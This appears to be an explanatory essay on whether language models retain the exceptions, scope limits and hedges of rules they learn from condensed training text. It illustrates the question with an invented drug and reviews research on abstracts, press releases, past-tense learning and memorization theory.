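# Do language models keep the exceptions when they learn the rule?

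## Rules, exceptions and hedges, and where a caveat can be lost

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by training on very large collections of text. Much of that text consists of rules, which are general statements about a class of cases, such as "birds fly", "residents pay this tax" or "this drug prevents strokes". Experts who state a rule carefully usually add a caveat, which is any wording that limits the rule. A zoologist might add that penguins can't fly, a tax lawyer might specify which residents owe nothing, and a medical researcher might note that few elderly patients joined the trial.

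Language models learn partly from condensed text, such as abstracts, journalists' summaries and web pages that developers now have other models rewrite as training material. These shorter versions often drop or weaken the caveats in the original. A model trained on them might learn only the rule, or it might learn the caveat too but leave it out of its answers. A developer would want to know which, because better training data will not help in the second case.

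### Three kinds of caveat

A careful researcher might write this sentence about tarvinol, an invented drug: "Tarvinol probably lowers the risk of stroke in adults aged 40 to 75 with high blood pressure, except in those with severe kidney disease." The rule is that tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke, and the rest of the sentence limits that rule.

The words about kidney disease give an exception, a class of cases that the rule seems to cover but does not hold for. Suppose that in patients with severe kidney disease, tarvinol prevents no strokes and causes bleeding. If a writer cuts the exception, only these patients are harmed, and the advice is as good as before for everyone else. The loss is easy to miss because, if one patient in fifty has severe kidney disease, the shortened rule will still be right 98% of the time in a test on randomly chosen patients.

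Exceptions can have exceptions too. If patients on dialysis do benefit from tarvinol, that is a counter-exception, and the rule applies to them again. Cutting a counter-exception does the opposite damage to cutting an exception, because a doctor then withholds a drug that would have worked. There also isn't always a complete list of exceptions to preserve. Richard Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can state all the exceptions to a legal rule. If Hart is right, a model can at most be expected to keep the exceptions somebody wrote down, and perhaps to leave room for others.

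"In adults aged 40 to 75 with high blood pressure" is a scope limit, wording that specifies for whom, when or under what conditions researchers showed the finding. It is easy to confuse with an exception, which marks a case where the finding is known not to hold. Researchers know that tarvinol fails in severe kidney disease, but they don't know whether it works for a woman of 82, who may well benefit. Without the scope limit, the sentence becomes "tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke", a generic (a general statement with no quantity word), and a reader will naturally extend it to people whom nobody studied. This is overgeneralization, which means applying or stating a rule more widely than the evidence or the source allows. The wider claim may be true, but nobody has checked it, and the reader can no longer see that.

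The hedge "probably" lowers the certainty of a claim without changing which patients it covers. In everyday prose a hedge may be little more than politeness, but in medicine some hedges have fixed meanings. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) sets out standard wording for each rating in GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence. A reviewer writes that a treatment "reduces" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably" or "likely" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. An editor who cuts "probably" from the tarvinol sentence to save a word therefore raises the stated certainty of the evidence from moderate to high.

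Their own example of the harm is a review of whether waiving surgical fees leads more people to have cataract surgery. The reviewers estimated that uptake nearly doubled (a risk ratio of 1.94), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.14 to 3.31 and they rated the certainty as low. A reader who learns only that uptake rises will take the policy as proven. The rating also reflects more than the width of that interval. Santesso and colleagues list risk of bias, disagreement between studies, indirect evidence and publication bias among the grounds for lowering it. One word can therefore stand for several doubts, and dropping it removes them all. This sort of hedge describes the evidence, which is a different matter from calibration, or whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

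### How a model learns from text

Training starts with pretraining. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the model as learning to predict the next token from the ones before it. After each wrong or unsure prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant.

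No step in this procedure marks one sentence as a rule and another as its exception; the model is trained to predict the tokens of both. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a base model as an approximation of the distribution of its training text. By that description, if nine out of ten documents about tarvinol omit "probably", a model that has fitted them well will omit it about nine times in ten in similar contexts.

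Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiology images or good answers to questions. Researchers also use it to teach a model new statements and test how it handles them. Post-training is the broader term for everything done after pretraining to turn the text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalizes others, often based on people's preferences. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 went through post-training and fine-tuning after pretraining, and that workers it engages help improve its models, partly by selecting the responses they prefer. If raters like short, confident answers, this stage can change how often a caveat appears in an answer, even when the model has learned the caveat well.

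After training, a user can also paste a document into the prompt, the text the model receives with a request. The model can then use the document without any change to its weights. It can still drop a caveat from the document, but poor storage in the weights cannot be the reason.

### Four points of loss

The exception and the hedge can be lost at four points between the researcher's sentence about tarvinol and a patient who asks a chatbot about it.

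The training text may never have included the caveat. A journalist reads the trial report and writes "Tarvinol lowers stroke risk", leaving out the exception for kidney disease, and the model trains on the journalist's version. Software that rewrites documents can drop exceptions in the same way at scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rewriting web documents for pretraining. One of the prompts, Distill, produces a condensed version that "retains essential information and technical terminology", so the kidney exception may be lost if the rewriting model doesn't treat it as essential. If no other document supplies the exception, the new model can at best guess it, for example because many other drugs cause trouble in patients with failing kidneys. In practice, a caveat will more often be rare than absent, and then the outcome also depends on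 what the model learns from rare text.

Or the text had the caveat and training did not store it. The full trial report was in the training data, but the model saw the exception twice and the bare rule ten thousand times, and its weights kept only the rule. Outsiders cannot read this off the weights of a commercial model, so researchers need a behavioral definition of storage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, supply one for facts in general. They give the model the source text up to the point where the answer would come, and ask it either to continue or to answer a question. For each such task *q* they compute a grade,

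g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses),

and they count the fact as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one task. To count it as known they demand more: the grade must pass 0.5 on every one of four questions, which vary the phrasing and ask about the fact in both directions. One success under easy conditions is enough to show that something is there, whereas knowledge ought to survive a change of wording.

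For tarvinol, the tester would give the model the trial report up to "except in those with" and check whether it continues with "severe kidney disease". This method works well for the exception, which has one right completion, but poorly for the hedge, because "probably lowers", "appears to lower" and "lowers" would all be acceptable continuations. Failure is also weaker evidence than success, because the tasks may not detect everything the weights contain.

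At the third point, the model has stored the caveat but leaves it out of its answer. For example, when a user asks what tarvinol does, the model answers only that it lowers the risk of stroke. When asked directly, the same model answers that people with severe kidney disease should avoid the drug and that the evidence is moderate. In a harder case, the direct question fails too, although the model can complete the original sentence. Calderon and colleagues call this a recall failure ("lost keys" in their title), as distinct from a fact that training never stored ("empty shelves"). *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such cases with a smaller cue, giving the model only the first token of the right answer and checking whether it produces the rest. Wrong first tokens of the same type serve as a control.

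Finally, even with the full tarvinol sentence in the prompt, the model can state the caveat and fail to apply it to a case. Suppose a user describes a man of 60 with high blood pressure whose kidneys filter at a rate of 18, where a healthy adult's rate is around 90 or more, and the model recommends tarvinol. The words "severe kidney disease" don't appear in the description, so the model has to infer the condition from the number and then let the exception override the rule. The model may also repeat a hedge without applying it. If the man already takes an older drug with firmer evidence behind it, "probably" is a reason to hesitate before switching, but the model may advise as if the word were absent.

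### Three ways to test for an exception

"Does the model know the exception?" is really three questions, and each needs its own test.

In a recall test, the model has to supply the exception itself, in answer to a question such as "In which patients does tarvinol not work?" The question "Does tarvinol work in severe kidney disease?" already names the exception, so a model that tends to answer "no" to worried-sounding questions will pass without having learned it.

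In a mention test, the tester asks about the rule and checks whether the model mentions the exception without being asked about it. A stock line such as "consult your doctor, as this may not suit everyone" should not count, because it would apply to any drug.

An application test describes a case where the exception applies, without stating the exception. The tester also needs a matching case where the rule holds, such as the same man with healthy kidneys. Otherwise, a model that advises everyone against tarvinol would get full marks.

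Examiners often assume that a person who can define a concept can also apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways, so a small set of questions, called a keystone, can rule out every human misunderstanding. For example, a student who can define a haiku can generally recognize one. The inference carries over to language models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were all façade, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong.

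The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related line in 1949 between knowing-that and knowing-how, and *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) uses it for the difference between describing a strategy and carrying it out. For measurement, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) has a simple formula, devised for questions about what other people believe or feel:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

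The gap between recall and application can easily be measured for exceptions too. A model that recalls 90% of a list of exceptions and applies 60% of them has a gap of 30 points. A model that recalls and applies only 20% has no gap but performs much worse, so the gap means little without both accuracies.

The results for tarvinol could combine in several ways, and each combination suggests a different diagnosis:

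| Recalls the exception when asked | Mentions it unasked | Applies it to the patient | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | The text lacked it, training did not store it, or the model cannot retrieve it |
| yes | no | yes | The model left it out of its answer |
| yes | yes | no | The model failed to apply it |
| no | no | yes | General caution about drugs and kidneys, or a stored exception that the question did not bring out |

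As the first row shows, question-and-answer tests alone cannot distinguish an exception that was missing from the training text from one that the model failed to store. To do that, researchers have to inspect the training text or control it from the start.

### Three views of what happens

One view is that caveats are lost from the text itself, when it is condensed before training. Another view, about storage, is that networks can learn a rule and its exceptions together when the text contains both. A third is that models store the caveats but leave them out of their answers.

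The views are partly compatible. Hedges could be lost mostly in the training text, and models could learn exceptions but leave them out of their answers. For any single caveat, however, the first and third views conflict, since a model can hardly leave out an exception that was missing from its training text and that it could not infer.

Failure to apply a caveat doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. A model could train on the complete tarvinol sentence, store it, quote it in full to the 60-year-old man, and still recommend the drug.

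## The view that condensed text has already lost the exceptions

A research finding usually reaches the public through shorter and shorter texts. Researchers write a paper of several thousand words and an abstract of about two hundred, a press officer writes a release, and journalists write their stories from the release. Each writer has to cut something, and caveats are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them. If a language model learns about the finding mainly from the short versions, no change to the network or post-training can bring those caveats back.

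Thelwall (2026) states this worry most directly in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* Copyright and paywalls often keep developers from using full papers, so a model may have only an article's abstract, or a blog post about it, to draw on. Thelwall calls the likely result a weak hallucination, in which the output contains no false fact but misrepresents how strong the evidence is.

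### Abstracts against discussions

To see whether abstracts could mislead a model in this way, Thelwall compared expressed certainty (how sure a text sounds, whether or not it is right) in three sections of the same papers. He took up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals from MDPI, an open-access publisher, chosen to cover fields from the humanities to chemistry and electronics. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, read each article in full. It first named the main result, so that all its scores would concern the same claim. It then rated how strongly the authors made that claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, on a scale from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong).

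Thelwall dropped the many articles that lacked one of the three sections, which left between 193 (*Humanities*) and 2,955 (*Healthcare*) per journal. The discussion had the lowest average score in six of the eight journals. The conclusion sometimes had the highest, and sometimes the abstract did, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*. Scores differed little between sections in the humanities and social science journals. Articles in these journals also had the weakest claims overall, so their abstracts may simply be worded as cautiously as the rest of the paper.

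The strong conclusions matter as much as the strong abstracts because a conclusion is part of the full text. A whole paper in one of these six fields gives a model trained on it at least two confident statements of the main claim and one cautious statement.

Thelwall's evidence comes from one publisher and one model, and he did not check the scores against human readers. He argues that no check was necessary, since what matters is how a language model would read the text. But GPT-OSS was given the entire article when it scored the abstract, whereas a model that trains on abstracts has only the abstract. GPT-OSS may also have scored discussions lower because it had learned that authors admit doubts there. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but with more than a thousand articles in each of the six journals, even a small difference would be. Thelwall also trained no model,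 so he shows that abstracts sound surer than discussions, but not that a model would sound surer after learning from abstracts.

He also measured certainty rather than exceptions. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) reviews the nearest evidence on exceptions, which comes from older work comparing biomedical abstracts with the full papers. Researchers found missing information, incomplete reporting of harms, and conclusions stronger than the evidence supported. The incomplete reporting of harms is relevant because an exception to a treatment rule often describes a harm that affects one group of patients.

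### Fewer hedges in newer abstracts

Abstracts in some fields have also become less cautious over time. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four leading machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and split them into those from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rate of hedges such as "may", "possibly", "suggest" and "likely" in the abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words such as "prove", "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed, going from 9.29 to 9.25.

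The percentage makes the fall look larger than it is, because most abstracts had no hedges even before ChatGPT. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the rates work out to about one hedge for every three abstracts before ChatGPT and one for every four after.

Jang and colleagues think AI-assisted writing is a likely cause. They argue that if researchers had become bolder, assertive words should have become more common too, whereas an AI editor that removes hedges would not change how often assertive words appear. The abstracts did not get shorter either, so a lack of space does not explain the change. But the comparison covers only two periods, so it can't show whether hedges were already declining.

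Hedges were already becoming rarer in at least one journal before ChatGPT. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) traced hedges through the full texts of research articles in *Science* from 1997 to 2021 and found a significant fall. According to the journal's own news report, as quoted by the website Behind the Black, the rate fell by about 40%, from 115.8 hedges per 10,000 words to 67.42. These rates are not comparable with those of Jang and colleagues, because Yao and colleagues counted many more terms, some 50 in all. In medicine, Bas describes an analysis of nearly 21 million abstracts from 1950 to 2021 that found the trend stated in her title, *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing*.

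By a rough calculation, an older drift could explain around a quarter of the fall that Jang and colleagues found. The decline in *Science* was a little over 2% a year, and the papers in the two halves of SciZoom are on average about two and a half years apart, so a drift at that speed would produce a fall of 5 or 6%. But machine learning may have had a faster drift.

The rest is hard to attribute to AI editing alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI tools had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held for their papers and the other abstracts hedged as before, the modified abstracts would have had to lose practically all their hedges for hedging to fall by 22.8% overall. If the true share was one half, they would have had to lose a little under half. A higher share is plausible, since estimates that rely on telltale words miss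 modified abstracts without them, as *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) points out.

Two studies with longer time series come closer to an answer. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, examined 149,452 civil engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025. They flagged an abstract as probably AI-influenced if it contained at least four words from a list of words whose use had jumped since 2022, two of them common and two rare. Hedging dropped noticeably from about 2024, and it dropped more in the flagged abstracts than in the rest. This is consistent with AI editing, but authors who use AI tools might already hedge less.

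Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used 638,937 preprint abstracts to fit a trend to the months before November 2022 and test whether the slope changed afterwards. The trend in hedging turned downward in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but upward on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute either change to AI. The medical result makes it harder to generalize from machine learning, especially because medicine is the field where a missing hedge is most likely to hurt somebody.

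AI editing sometimes adds caution instead of removing it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave a range of models paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They then counted the qualifications that the supplied text did not support. In paragraphs analyzing results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words and GPT-6-astra's revisions had 1.30. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models added almost none. Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers and judged most of the added qualifications redundant, but they found that when the model withdrew a claim altogether, the claim had usually been overstated.

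AI drafts of medical notes seem to be too certain in some places and too hedged in others. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed off. Clinicians' rewording made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain, while the hedging in about nine out of ten sections did not change. Future training text may therefore have fewer hedges in some fields and more in others, and some of the added hedges won't reflect the strength of the evidence.

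### Press releases and news

People left caveats out of accounts of science long before software could summarize it for them. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. The study graded causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A release counted as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion.

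By this measure, 33% of releases about correlational studies exaggerated the causal claim, 36% of releases about animal or cell studies made stronger claims about humans than the paper did, and 40% of all releases gave more direct advice than the paper. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Sumner and colleagues take the paper as the baseline, so they don't count overstatement in the paper itself, and the true rates are probably higher.

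Caveats also passed from press releases into news stories. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined another 534 press releases, from medical and scientific journals, and looked for explicit warnings, such as a statement that the study could not prove cause and effect. Only 14% of releases that made claims from correlational research included one. When the release had a caveat, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it had none. Releases with a causal caveat got at least as much coverage as those without, although press officers often fear that caveats put journalists off.

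Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news held for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for animal studies, but disappeared for advice. They suspect this is because of how the study defined exaggerated advice. Under the coding rules, a press officer who reports that chocolate may protect against a disease, and sensibly adds that readers should not overindulge, has exaggerated the advice.

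However, a large study of certainty in science news, reported by the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI, 2022), found that journalists are more careful than their reputation suggests and tend to tone claims down. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) helps explain the disagreement. It analyzed 1.1 million matched pairs of findings from papers and news, and found that journalists lower the certainty of findings from abstracts but overstate findings from limitations sections. This may only reflect differences in how scientists word those sections. Taken at face value, the result means that news stories weaken claims the abstract made strongly and drop caution from the section where the paper expressed it most carefully.

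*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that causal overstatement in British press releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first Sumner study had attracted wide publicity. Other causes or chance could also explain the drop. Even if press releases have improved, a model that trains on the web also trains on the releases from before 2015.

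### Caveats that nobody wrote

In the cases so far, the paper included the caveat and somebody later left it out. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that the problem often starts earlier. Drawing on findings from across the cognitive sciences, they argue that researchers generalize automatically, rather than by considering how far the sample lets them extend the result, as is usually assumed. Researchers move from the people they studied to people in general, often without noticing, and caution takes deliberate effort. A scope limit can therefore be missing from every version of a finding, including the full paper.

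*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* offers some support for this view. It reviews prospective studies published in 2022 and 2023 in the four highest-impact medical journals. Generics were frequent in the studies' conclusions, and about half the studies generalized beyond the population they had studied. The review found no evidence that this half had larger or more nationally diverse samples than the rest. We would expect this if researchers generalize by reflex, since researchers who were weighing their evidence would presumably generalize more when they had larger or more diverse samples.

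This doesn't prove a bias, however. *Generics in science communication* also offers a more mundane explanation: generics are short, journals limit space, and editors may find heavy hedging ugly. If space is the problem, longer texts in the training data should contain the missing scope limits, but if researchers overgeneralize by default, a longer text may repeat the broad claim in more words. Even then, the methods section will normally describe who took part, so a model could in principle connect a finding in adults aged 40 to 75 with its limits, though it would have to make that connection itself.

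### What survives in the rest of the training data

Thelwall's scores show a difference of degree, and many abstracts still represent their papers well. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues checked 10,000 biomedical abstracts against the full articles, using four automatic measures of whether the article supports its abstract. On one measure, which uses a language model as judge, the median score was 0.90 out of 1, and a tenth of the abstracts scored 0.80 or less. The measures agreed only partly with one another, and one hardly agreed with the rest. They are also designed to catch unsupported statements more than omissions. An abstract that says "Tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke" but omits the kidney exception reported in the paper could still score well, because the paper supports that statement.

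Some hedges can also be cut without losing information, such as one of the two in "possibly suggests". An analysis of about 1,000 articles, described on the blog of Oxford University Press (2020), found that as authors use more words like "may" and "could", these doubled hedges increase even faster. The number of hedges per 1,000 words therefore doesn't measure how much information has been lost, because it counts a "possibly" added out of nervousness the same as the "probably" a GRADE reviewer uses to report moderate certainty.

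A more serious objection is that models also train on full papers. Thelwall notes that publishers now sell their articles to AI companies, and many papers are free. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues released 1.88 million biomedical articles under permissive licenses, each on average about eighteen times as long as its abstract. Any developer can use the cautious discussion in these papers, but how much of it reaches a model depends on how the text is prepared. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues removed tables, figures and supplementary files, which is reasonable for a dataset about summarizing prose. But trial reports often list side effects and subgroup results in tables, so developers who clean their pretraining data the same way would delete some exceptions. Developers who have models rewrite documents for training condense the text further.

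Finally, an exception missing from one document may appear in another. This objection is stronger for exceptions than for other caveats. A drug label, a treatment guideline or a textbook on kidney disease can state that "patients with severe kidney disease should not take tarvinol" without mentioning the original trial. A hedge can't be stated separately in this way because it describes the evidence for one claim, and a text that repeats the claim without "probably" gives no sign that the word is missing. Scope limits fall somewhere in between, since a later review may point out that nobody has tested the drug in people over 75.

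Other documents can supply a missing exception only if their writers used different sources, and the press release studies show how often they don't. About one in ten news stories written from a release without a caveat would include one, so a hundred such stories would repeat the rule far more often than they mention its limits. For a well-known drug, then, the kidney exception is likely to be rare in the training data rather than absent.

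## The view that networks can learn the rule and its exceptions together

A rare exception in the training data is useful only if the network learns it. There has long been reason to doubt that it will, because a network that has learned the rule can already answer almost every case, and the few examples that contradict the rule look like errors in the data. Supporters of the second view reply that a large enough network has the capacity to learn both the rule and the exceptions.

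### The past-tense debate

English speakers form the past tense of thousands of verbs by adding "-ed", but about 180 verbs break the rule, such as "go", which becomes "went". *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes a small neural network that contained no explicit rule. It learned from pairs of stems and past tenses, and it produced many regular and irregular forms with a single set of connections. Many linguists had assumed that this takes two mechanisms, a rule for the regular verbs and a memory for the rest.

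Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network did not learn the past tense very well. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) recounts their estimate that it preferred the right form for only about 67% of English verb stems. The network also made errors that children rarely make, such as the blend "ated" and the invented irregular "pang" for "pinged". Pinker and Prince argued that people apply a rule to regular verbs and memorize the irregular ones.

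Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell found that most of these criticisms no longer applied to an encoder-decoder network, a newer design that reads the whole stem before it writes the past tense. It avoided the odd errors and did better than a non-neural system built along Pinker and Prince's lines. *Are we there yet?* (2019) tested such networks on invented verbs and found some broad similarities to people. Both produced more irregular forms for verbs that resembled many real irregular ones. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate. The outcome matters little for whether exceptions survive, because both sides agreed that one learner ends up with the rule and the irregular forms, and disagreed about whether that takes one mechanism or two.

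Children who say "goed" are unlikely to be copying an adult, so they must be extending a pattern. *Overregularization in language acquisition* analyzes 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the everyday speech of 83 children and reports a median error rate of only 2.5%. The children had also used correct forms for a long time before their first error. The paper proposes that a remembered form normally blocks the rule, and that children apply the rule when they fail to retrieve that form. A child who says "goed" may therefore still know "went". By the same reasoning, a chatbot that once recommends tarvinol to a patient with kidney failure may still have the exception in its weights.

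Irregular verbs are an easy case, though, because many of the most common verbs in English are irregular, and a child hears a form like "went" many times a day.

### Rules and facts in one network

The past-tense networks showed that one system can learn both, but not under what conditions. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training example is a list x of d random numbers, and it has a label of +1 or −1. A hidden list of weights w defines the rule:

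label = sign(w · x / √d)

The rule multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and takes the sign of the sum. The rule decides the label for a share 1 − ε of the examples, and a coin toss decides it for the remaining share ε. Farné and colleagues call the coin-toss examples facts, because a learner can't work out their labels and has to memorize them. The learner sees every example with its label, but it doesn't see the weights or which labels came from the coin toss.

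They score the learner on both tasks:

generalization error = share of new examples where its answer differs from the rule's

memorization error = share of facts in the training data where its answer differs from the label

Half of the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance, so only a share ε/2 of the labels contradict it. At ε = 0.1, 10% of the labels are facts, but only 5% are exceptions to the rule. A learner that has found the rule exactly and memorized nothing still gets half of the facts right, so its memorization error is 50%, not 100%.

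The simplest learner has one weight for each of the d numbers. It can match the hidden weights and get half of the facts wrong, or it can shift its weights to fit the facts, which makes it less accurate on the rule. Farné and colleagues found no setting that kept the errors on both the rule and the facts reasonably low.

A larger network escapes this dilemma. Farné and colleagues analyze very wide networks in which only the last layer learns. Such a network in effect compares a new input with every training example and weighs their labels by similarity. For their purposes the similarity can take the form

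K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs, and a and b depend on the design of the network. An input has an overlap of 1 with itself. Two unrelated inputs have an overlap of around 1/√d, which is 0.01 if d is 10,000. The first term is then tiny for any one pair, but thousands of examples that follow the same rule push the answer in the same direction, and together they reproduce the rule. The second term is about 0.0001 for two different inputs and 1 for an input compared with itself. It can therefore correct the answer for one training example while leaving nearly all other answers alone. The simplest learner has b = 0, which is why it has nowhere to put the facts.

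In one of their settings, with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples per dimension, even an ideal learner given the process that generated the data would get 20.1% of new cases wrong, because so few examples don't determine the hidden weights. The best network they compared got 20.3% wrong when best tuned. With less regularization, it could fit nearly all the facts and still generalize well.

Regularization is a penalty on large weights, which developers use to keep a network from fitting accidents in its training data. The trouble is that an exception and a typing error look the same to the learner, since each is a label that contradicts the rule. A penalty makes both expensive to store. For networks that minimize the squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the penalty λ that gives the lowest generalization error:

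λ = max{ a(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b, 0 }

At ε = 0.1, the best penalty for learning the rule is 0.94a − b, or zero if b is larger than 0.94a. A network with b = 0.94a needs practically no penalty, so it learns the rule as well as any network of this kind can and still recalls every fact. If b is smaller, the best penalty for the rule makes the network forget some facts. If b is larger, the network recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. At ε = 0.2, the balance point rises to b = 1.45a, so a network needs relatively more room for memory when exceptions are more common.

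A developer who adjusts the penalty by testing on new cases could erase exceptions without noticing, because the new cases all follow the rule. The tarvinol rule that is right for 98% of patients would also pass such a test.

Real networks also learn their inner layers, which this theory leaves out. To see whether that helps, Farné and colleagues trained image networks on 6,144 photos. Cats had one label and dogs the other, while 1,228 cars had random labels. At the setting that classified new cats and dogs best, a two-layer network still failed to memorize some of the cars' labels, but a four-layer network memorized them all. This supports the view, but the task may be too easy a test. Cars look nothing like cats, so a network can easily separate them. Patients with kidney disease are harder to separate because they resemble the patients for whom tarvinol works. The study also tested memory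 on the training photos, but a chatbot has to apply the kidney exception to patients who aren't in its training documents.

### Exceptions that disturb the rule

The facts in this model have no bearing on one another. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) uses a ranking task to show that the balance is harder to reach when an exception conflicts with what the rule implies about other cases. Suppose there are nine sports teams, and a network learns only that team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on down to team 9. It should infer that team 1 beats team 3. Suppose it also learns one exception, that team 6 beats team 4, although 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6. A good learner would store this loop and still infer that team 3, which is above the loop, beats team 7, which is below it.

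Cheng and Lippl solve the same general kind of wide network for this task. It learns a rank for each team, and for a new pair its answer depends only on the difference between the two ranks. For a pair from the training data it adds a memory of that pair:

prediction = m × (trained answer) + (1 − m) × (difference in rank), where m = α / (α + 1/c)

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the network represents a pair of teams as a unit rather than as two separate teams, and c is larger when regularization is weaker. At α = 0 the network can only rank the teams, so it can't represent a loop. At α = 1 it is a lookup table that stores every trained pair but can't predict the others. A common simple network has an α of about 0.15. At that value, memory supplies 94% of the answer when c = 100, but only 13% when c = 1.

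Between the extremes, the exception distorts the ranks themselves. Within the loop, the ranks typically rise where they should fall, which lowers the teams above the loop and raises the teams below it. If α is too high or regularization is too strong, team 7 ranks above team 3, and the network consistently gets that pair wrong. Without the exception, it makes no such mistake at any α below 1.

Strong regularization also causes errors on the training pairs. The network still gets the exception right ("6 beats 4") but starts to get the ordinary cases beside it wrong ("4 beats 5" and "5 beats 6"). Regularization harms the rule here because every inference from the top of the table to the bottom depends on ranks that the exception has distorted, whereas some regularization could help the rule in the model of Farné and colleagues.

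Cheng and Lippl tested whether language models behave this way by fine-tuning four small Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on real and invented sports teams and on poker hands. Without an exception, the models inferred the missing pairs well. With an exception, they still did better than chance among the teams above the loop and among those below it. Their results on the loop and on pairs that spanned it varied widely, and some were worse than chance.

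One exception among nine trained pairs is a high proportion, and most expert rules are supported by far more evidence. Even so, these errors are a reason to test the cases close to an exception as well as the exception itself. A model might learn to withhold tarvinol in severe kidney disease and then wrongly withhold it in mild kidney disease too.

### Rare exceptions in an artificial language

A network that learns both the rule and its exceptions may know only the rule at first. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues looked for this stage in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), using an artificial language of commands that edit strings of letters. "Echo" repeats the last letter and "reverse" reverses the string, so "reverse echo A B C" should give "C C B A". They then changed the meaning of four pairs of commands whenever the two commands in a pair occurred together. The correct answer to this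 example became "A B C C", which the network could learn only from the exceptions.

Hupkes and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a recurrent one, a convolutional one and a transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the main experiment, the number of exceptions was 0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer command in the pair. All three networks overgeneralized early in training. At the peak, the recurrent network applied the rule to 68% of the exceptions, the convolutional one to 79% and the transformer to 88%. Their accuracy on the language as a whole followed the same order (79%, 85% and 92%), so the networks that were best at the rules also overgeneralized most. Hupkes and colleagues therefore treat overgeneralization as a sign that a network has learned the rule.

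With more training, the transformer and the convolutional network switched to the correct answers for the exceptions. The recurrent network often stopped following the rule without learning the exception. Children learn in a different order, saying "went" before they say "goed".

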